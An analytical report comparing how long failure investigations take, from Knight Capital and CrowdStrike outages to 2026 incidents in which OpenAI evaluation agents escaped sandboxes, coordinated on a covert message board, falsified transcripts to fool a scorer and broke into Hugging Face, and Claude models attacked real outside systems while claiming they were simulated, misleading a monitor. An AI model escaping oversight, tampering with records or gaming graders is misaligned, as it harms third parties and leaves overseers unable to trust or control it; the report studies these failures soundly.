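Knight used an automated router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete, and in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused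 the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When trading opened on 1 August, that signal started Power Peg on the eighth server, where it kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight had a record of the fault before trading opened at 9:30 a.m. Between 8:01 and the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening. Engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

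More data would hardly have helped Knight that morning. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure, or clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, could have stopped the orders without anyone diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that Knight had neither. It also found that after Knight traded on leftover test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, the firm fixed only that particular fault.

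The 441 days are a poor measure of how long it took to understand the software, because the SEC also had to decide whether Knight had broken a rule on risk controls. To do that, it examined more than a year of written procedures and internal reviews, as well as a certificate signed by the chief executive. Knight then settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022 shows an even wider gap between explanation and penalty. A trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup acknowledged within a day that a trader had entered a transaction wrongly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority announced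 fines totalling £61.6 million on 22 May 2024, 751 days after the error. Here too a warning had appeared in time, but the trader dismissed it. It was a pop-up containing 711 alerts, which could be dismissed without scrolling through them.

Two technology companies explained their failures much faster, without waiting for a regulator. The security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand. It published a preliminary review on 24 July and a full analysis on 6 August, 18 days after the failure. The update contained a rule that checked 21 values, but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read a value that was not there.

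Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, published an explanation of its 18 November 2025 outage the same day. A change to database permissions had caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software used to recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the result was correct or faulty depending on which part of the database answered the query. Engineers restored most traffic after about three hours.

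Cloudflare promptly explained its November 2025 outage, but 17 days later, on 5 December, a different configuration change spread through its network and caused another, shorter outage. Cloudflare said that the safeguards it had planned after November would have helped, but that it had not finished installing them.

### When many parties held the records

On 15 October 2014, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning, with no news to explain it. The *Joint Staff Report* (2015) by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC appeared 271 days later, on 13 July 2015. Bonds and bond futures trade in separate markets under different regulators, so the five agencies had to combine records from several trading platforms.

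Unlike the SEC staff in May 2010, the investigators had data from the main platforms that identified the firms behind the trades, which allowed them to reject several explanations. No large order appeared to have driven the swing, and firms' overall holdings changed only modestly during the 12 minutes. Fast trading firms had stayed in the market, although they offered to trade smaller quantities. The futures exchange had begun processing orders more slowly just before the swing, as traders sent it an unusual number of cancellations, but the investigators could not say whether this had contributed.

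The report concluded that "no single cause is apparent in the data", even though the agencies had detailed data on the most active parts of the market during the key 12 minutes. Staff called the findings preliminary and the data an incomplete snapshot, so the missing data may have held the answer. More than five years after the swing, Harkrader and Puglia (2020) were still adding to the study of that day in *Retrospective*, by looking at the related market in mortgage bonds.

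The share market opening of 24 August 2015 is the closest thing to a test of MIDAS. Prices fell sharply in the first minutes, and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 funds and shares under the price-band system that had replaced the first circuit breakers of 2010. SEC staff published a research note in December, about four months later, which was only slightly faster than the nearly five months taken for the flash crash report. The two documents are also not equivalent. The note described prices, order books and pauses in detail but did not offer an agreed cause, whereas the 2010 report tried to explain a chain of events across two markets.

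Records of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 were even more scattered than those of the trading failures. Grid operators, distribution companies and the owners of individual power plants each held part of the evidence. The grid collapsed at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time, in a cascade of disconnections that took well under a minute. A Spanish government committee reported on 17 June, after 50 days, that excessive voltage had caused plants to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report on 3 October, after 158 days, and left the root causes for a later report.

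The physical sequence was reasonably clear by June, but responsibility was still disputed. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said that conventional power plants had failed to hold the voltage down as the rules required. The power companies replied that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few of those plants to control it. The government committee found fault with both. Better measurements can show how much a plant did to control the voltage, but not how large a safety margin the operator should have arranged the day before.

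| Event | Main course | Who held the records | First account of the mechanism | Fuller explanation | Official penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | One firm | 1 day | 441 days | 441 days |
| US Treasury market, 15 October 2014 | 12 minutes | Several platforms | None agreed | 271 days, with no single cause | None |
| US share opening, 24 August 2015 | About the first hour | Many exchanges and brokers | None agreed | About four months, mostly descriptive | None |
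| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | Minutes | Mostly one bank | Within a day | 751 days | 751 days |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes until withdrawal | One firm | 5 days | 18 days | Not applicable |
| Iberian grid, 28 April 2025 | Seconds | Many companies | 50 days | 158 days, without root causes | Disputed responsibility |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About three hours | One firm | Same day | Same day | Not applicable |

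These seven cases cannot show a trend, because they come from different industries and are not a random sample. The quick explanations are also the ones that companies chose to publish, and a firm that took a year to understand an outage might never say so.

Comparing failures that had one record-holder with failures that had many doesn't isolate the effect of access to records, because CrowdStrike and Cloudflare also had an easier kind of failure to explain. Engineers can load the faulty file again and watch the program crash. If they restore the old file and the network recovers, that is further evidence that they have found the fault. Nobody can rerun the Treasury market of 15 October 2014 without the cancelled orders. If one firm had held all the market's records, the agencies would have saved some time, but they still could not have tested an explanation by repeating the event.

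When one organization holds all the records, outsiders see only what it chooses to release or what a regulator or court can make it hand over. The same applies to AI agents' transcripts. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had good reason to explain their failures quickly because they had customers to reassure, but a firm that expects to be sued may have the opposite incentive.

### Which delays better records can remove

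Better records help most when the delay comes from data that nobody kept or that investigators cannot use. MIDAS has largely removed the need to rebuild the order books of US exchanges, and the audit trail has cut the time needed to collect linked share orders from months to days. For the flash crash, saving all of the roughly 75 days the SEC spent assembling share data would have moved the final report from the end of September to mid-July at most, and interviews with traders would probably have taken up some of the time saved.

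When many parties hold the data, common formats and accurate clocks help with the technical part of the problem. The rest of the problem is who has the right to see which data. The audit trail solved this for US shares by requiring every firm to report daily, before anything had gone wrong. It took 14 years and still faces lawsuits, which suggests that the arrangement is hard to copy. It also covers only one group of markets, while failures like the flash crash cross into others.

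Better records do less to settle disputes about cause. They can narrow the argument, as when the Treasury report ruled out a single large order. But the cause of the flash crash is still disputed, although researchers have studied every completed E-mini trade, and the dispute over the Iberian grid is partly about what each party ought to have done.

Better records do the least to shorten legal proceedings. Within a day, Knight and Citigroup could each outline what had happened, but the penalties came more than a year later for Knight and more than two years later for Citigroup. A regulator must establish what the rules required, hear the firm's response and usually negotiate a settlement. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, more than two months after CrowdStrike had published its full technical analysis of the software fault. Other firms could check their own systems for unused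 code, or for warnings that staff could dismiss unread, without waiting for these proceedings.

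## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: early signs seen but not understood

An AI agent works on a task in a loop. The model writes some reasoning, issues a command to a computer, reads the result and decides what to do next, often many hundreds of times. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each a separate agent with its own task.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this; they were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that tests how well a model can attack software. Developers use such evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs. ExploitGym was new; Willison dates the paper describing it to 11 May 2026. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve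 a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking for the test because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. They could install software packages from a shared internal store, which ran a program called Artifactory and fetched packages from the internet. The agents came to use this store both to get out of their sandboxes and to communicate with each other.

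Many ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to the technical report the company published on 26 August. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The longer an agent worked on a task it could not solve, the more likely it was to look for another way to pass.

### Signs from April to July

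| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first stray file to the package store | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes in the store | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team | None that OpenAI describes |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the store | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
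| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Responders rebuilt the store and closed the known route |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nobody until 19 July | None |

The message board began with a mistake by OpenAI. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file for its task but could not reach it, so it left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload the file. The next day, other agents found such notes and started adding their own.

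The staff who responded to the alert of 27 June traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using the store as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. They still advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. The agents had gained administrator control the evening before and kept it for another eight days.

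Late on 4 July, the volume of the agents' activity made the store unavailable. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that somebody had taken full control of the store. They took it offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they brought a rebuilt store online, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

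### Why the signs did not add up

At least three groups at OpenAI had seen part of the problem. One team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, and the on-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June. But on 5 July, the company's leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed, or why it mattered that agents were talking to each other. The United Airlines crew's warning before the crash of TWA Flight 514 also failed to reach people who needed it, but they worked for another airline.

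The type of test probably made the signs harder to interpret. An ExploitGym agent is supposed to hack something, so a network scan from one might look like the test working as intended. Once staff had traced the scan to a known evaluation, they had a partial and reassuring explanation for it.

The events of 5 July also looked like an ordinary break-in, in which an intruder had used a flaw to gain privileges and create an account. The responders competently followed the standard procedure of closing the flaw, revoking the credentials and rebuilding the machine. OpenAI concedes in its report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the categories that safety and security teams use, and that recognising it may take specialists from several teams. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, which probably made it harder to gather those specialists, though OpenAI does not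 mention this.

OpenAI already used monitoring software that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, claims that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But the claim may make the monitor look better than it is, because OpenAI expanded it after the incident, knowing what had happened.

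Missing the earliest signs is understandable. Investigators found the 20 April file only by searching backwards from a known incident, and at the time it was one odd file in a store that served a huge number of training runs. Missing the significance of the evidence on 27 June and 5 July is much harder to excuse, because people were already looking at it. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post, published the same day, says they "should have".

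### A fix that lasted 47 hours

The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Later that day, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through it and failed each time, so anyone who checked would have thought the repair was working. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the store came online and about a day after the evaluations restarted. By 16:01 that afternoon, the agents had a message board again.

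The repair closed the intended flaw, but the agents then found others. Even a perfect analysis of the June flaw would not have revealed which ones they would use in July. The responders needed instead to understand that agents stuck on impossible tasks were treating the store as a way out and sharing whatever they discovered. Rebuilding the store erased the old messages but didn't change the model. During the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available, OpenAI was training the model that led the July break-in. Its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of probing.

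According to the chronology in OpenAI's report, agents set up message boards in the store in May, on a second copy of the store in June, and again within two days of the evaluations restarting in July. The scale of the break-in may have been unusual, but the behaviour that led to it had happened repeatedly, which makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier that resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

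The circuit breakers of June 2010 were also adopted without an explanation of the failure, but they did not depend on knowing its cause. The equivalent on 6 July would have been to leave the evaluations switched off or to cut the sandboxes off from the store altogether. OpenAI did both soon after the alert of 19 July, long before it could explain the agents' behaviour, and later paused some training as well. The repair of 6 July was closer to Knight Capital's narrow fix after its smaller loss in 2011.

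The agents were back on the internet two days after the repair, and OpenAI's full explanation appeared 51 days after it, so the ratio of lag to interval was about 26. Despite that ratio, slow reconstruction was mostly not the problem. People at OpenAI had known since late May that agents were communicating across tasks and had reached the internet, and those two facts would probably have justified keeping the evaluations off.

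### The break-in and its discovery

The evaluations that began on 7 July launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three are researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

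On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July agents began extracting internal data from Hugging Face, and by late afternoon they were running commands on its servers. They went from one compromised server process to administrator-level control in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other data. Some agents declined to take part, and a few wrote that the attack was unethical.

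The break-in ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. The attack had already slowed because a large fraction of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why those agents stopped.

Two days is slow compared with Slammer or the flash crash, and Hugging Face's staff were able to intervene. They published a first account on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI tools analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. The company had first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2 instead, a model with freely available weights that it could run on its own machines. The company established fairly quickly what the intruder had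 done, but it did not know who the intruder was or which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

On Sunday 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents gained much deeper control of OpenAI's research systems. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.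 Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its records.

The discovery was partly luck. The alert of 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems that was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have stayed unaware for longer, although Hugging Face would presumably have asked about the server name eventually.

| Date in 2026 | Milestone | Days after the break-in ended |
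|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Containment at Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | First public account, with the intruder unknown | 3 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects related activity | 6 |
| 20 July | Attribution, by comparing the two companies' records | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 8 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | 14 |
| 5 August | OpenAI reveals the signs from May at a security conference | 23 |
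| 26 August | OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood report | 44 |

Attribution came five weeks before the full explanation, whereas in the flash crash the explanation came first. Attribution was quick here because one company owned the agents, held their records, and chose to come forward.

### How the explanation changed

OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement of 21 July that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, and this prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The announcement did not mention the message board or anything that had happened before July. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". OpenAI added seven bullet points on 28 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives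 us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) noted that these still left out when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they put most of their joint effort into getting round this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack did nothing for their scores and they could simply have submitted the flags.

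OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, although its blog post discusses the scorer. After 44 days, the order of events was reasonably settled, but the agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face were slightly less clear.

The reason the model was disposed to act this way is even less certain. OpenAI searched the records of earlier training runs and found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. In some cases the agents earned rewards for them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the later behaviour, and a rising trend in one training run can't support a much stronger claim. Nobody outside the company has checked this.

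### Six days, 1,300 transcripts

The outside investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. The Decoder reported that METR had just urged AI companies to allow independent investigations of their most serious incidents. OpenAI invited the three investigators back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August.

The extra visits changed the findings. On the first two, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts using a simpler rule, which included any agent that had used the main message board. Without duplicates, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit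 they learned that it was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers.

Besides the transcripts, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To find out how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, though, so they could read a little over 90 percent of the activity. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.

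Three people could not have read this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all.

The investigators used AI agents for most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) put its value at about $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and Wijk and colleagues call them "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the mistake went unnoticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

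The analysis agents also tended to take the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have caught a lie.

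The METR and Redwood team had almost all its data within 34 days of the break-in, much sooner than the SEC's staff did in 2010, and could read the agents' reasoning directly. Interpreting the data was the slow part, and the tools that sped it up also made the result less certain.

### Records that the agents had altered

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In at least 96 of them, or about 7 percent, the record shows one command where the computer ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST".

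Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed large-scale tampering, because they would have expected to see some moderately ambitious attempts too. They cannot rule it out, since a successful forgery would be designed to leave little trace. Agents may also have tampered with the message board. OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete them. The investigators had no transcripts from that day, so they could not check whether agents had done so.

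The two reports seem to disagree about whether the agents altered records. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given the METR and Redwood team. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report reconciles them, and the team did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

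The agents' written reasoning is probably more trustworthy than the record of their actions, though one would expect the opposite from a human suspect. The agents apparently did not try to falsify their reasoning, and seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a human reader. Future agents may not assume that their reasoning will go unread, especially if they have read about this incident.

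### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which was added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report to the company. According to the published version, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

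Critics objected that an inquiry on these terms is not truly independent, since METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for free computing and for access to future incidents. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgment calls in drafting and editing. But they stand by their substantive conclusions and add that METR took no payment from OpenAI.

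The report itself is some evidence in their favour. It describes hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds, and it contradicts OpenAI's first account of the motive. OpenAI's choice of these people also suggests that it did not want a whitewash. Cotra, one of the three, later wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

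The limits on scope left more unexplained than the redactions did. The investigators' scope excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the safeguards, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. They could therefore explain how the agents behaved after the restart on 7 July, but not why OpenAI had restarted the evaluations. OpenAI's own report also gives little explanation of that decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, found the report disappointing for this reason and complained of a lack of self-reflection about decision making and safety culture in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report also omitted the instructions the agents had received.

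OpenAI has given the only public account of why the warnings of late May and 27 June had no effect. It is a few sentences long and describes what leaders did not know. The company says it is still reviewing how it handled those weeks.

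## Anthropic's 2026 incidents: months undetected and a revised explanation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest of these dated from April. In August, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January.

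All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by a partner company, Irregular. As in ExploitGym, the model had to find a flag by attacking a target, here a fictional organisation. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so it did not need to break out of a sandbox as OpenAI's agents had. The instructions also set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Each model worked alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

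| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | How the model mostly described the systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of a machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied a company's user records and, in the run studied most closely, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
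| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one outside system | Simulated, until near the end | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking |

### Complete records that nobody had read

These runs were slow enough for a person to stop, but no one was watching. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the task eight times after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command for doing so didn't work.

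Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. For most others, it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed either. But the public software repository's automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, which contained that part of the incident long before Anthropic knew about it.

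The April incident went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks, and the January one for at least six months. For almost all of that time, the transcripts existed but nobody had read the relevant ones. Once Anthropic looked, it found the first three incidents in about a day. It had mainly needed a reason to search, which OpenAI's announcement provided, whereas the SEC's staff had to spend the summer of 2010 assembling their data.

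### Searching 481 million transcripts

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose any incidents quickly, the company used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent decides where to look instead of applying one fixed test to every record. Staff found a gap in the search while gathering transcripts for METR's planned independent inquiry, which helped uncover an incident.

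Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and sub-agent logs. It first scanned them all for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9 percent, that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Running a simple test on every transcript, then having a more careful reader check whatever it flags, is probably safer than letting an agent choose where to look. But re-finding four known incidents is a weak check on the method, because its designers already knew what those incidents looked like. A stronger check would be to hide unfamiliar kinds of incident among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

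An AI model used as the reader may also be misled by what it reads. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, without the written reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. The large search did catch this incident, so its reviewer was not misled to the same extent, but it might have accepted a similar claim elsewhere.

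Other organisations have since searched their own records. The UK government's AI Security Institute scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### From a faulty connection to a faulty model

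Anthropic published its first explanation, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, a week after the search began. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend. According to this explanation, the models attacked real systems because they had been misinformed, and they had "arguably reasonably" taken those systems for simulations.

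By 31 August the company was also describing two faults in the models. The detailed assessment of 9 September calls them biased reasoning and recklessness. The first means that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and the second that they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still regarded the open connection as the immediate cause, but it no longer accepted that the models had simply made an honest mistake.

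The July account already contained much of the evidence for the new explanation. It reported that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and continued in all four runs, and that Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" before persuading itself that the internet was simulated. The weight Anthropic gave to what the models had written about their beliefs changed more than the facts did.

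Anthropic conceded in September that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said that wanting to disclose the incidents promptly had constrained its first analysis. That is a fair defence of publishing early, but not really of the claims about beliefs, because the company could have published the same events on the same day and left the models' motives open.

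Publishing early had benefits. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began, told the victims on 27 July, and urged other developers to make similar searches on 30 July. It could do all this without knowing why the models had acted as they did. The explanation mattered more for deciding what to fix, because a developer who believed the July explanation could have closed the connection and rewritten the instructions without changing the model's training.

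Despite the extra time, Anthropic's September assessment got two details wrong that its July account had right. The July account said that the malicious package was online for about an hour and that the internal model had compromised one company's system. The September assessment changed these to about 90 minutes and several systems, and Anthropic corrected both the next day.

### Replaying a run with altered evidence

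A language model chooses each step based on the text before it, with some randomness. Investigators can therefore cut a transcript just before an important decision and give the model the same text many times to find how often it makes each choice. Then they change one piece of the text, such as a sign that a website is real, and repeat the test. If the model's choices change much, that piece probably affected the original decision. Nobody could test the effect of Navinder Sarao's orders on the flash crash this way.

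The table shows how often each model carried on in some of Anthropic's replays. The models' figures are not directly comparable because the replays started at different kinds of decision and ran for different numbers of steps.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Carried on, unchanged | Carried on, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
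| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An explicit ban in the user's instructions | 69% | 0% |
| Internal model | Company details altered to look fake | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |

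With the added signs, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead just as often. This is the best evidence against the July explanation, since a model that attacked only because it thought everything was fake should have attacked less once it had doubts. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of the replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

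Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It had already identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Further proof that the company was real therefore made little difference, but the model mostly stopped when something in the transcript showed that the company was not part of the exercise.

The replays also undermined a hopeful conclusion from July. Anthropic had observed that its most recent model was the only one of the three to stop on its own, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers restarted that model from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts. If every further ten actions gave it a fresh and independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

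1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 43 percent.

But the chances may not be independent. A model that has dismissed one warning in its reasoning may be likely to dismiss the next, and so could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Researchers can also put a different model into the same situation. In these replays, newer models were not consistently safer. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it held back in about 23 percent of replays, while the newer Opus 5 held back in all of them. At the point where the internal model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85 percent of the time.

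Timing also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity comes to outweigh the instruction.

A replay only approximates the incident. In the longer replays, another Claude model invented the responses of outside systems. The transcript also still contained whatever the model had done before the cut. Inserting any text can change behaviour too. When researchers started the internal model's reasoning with a neutral statement, the model stopped in 14 percent of attempts instead of 5.5 percent, so some of the effect of other statements may come from the interruption itself.

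The "real" internet in a replay is also fake. In separate tests that simulated such an exercise from the beginning, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and Opus 5 did so in 31 percent. In every harmful run, the model correctly said that its surroundings were at least partly fake. This makes it hard to tell how much of this behaviour would occur in a real system, which is what the tests were meant to show.

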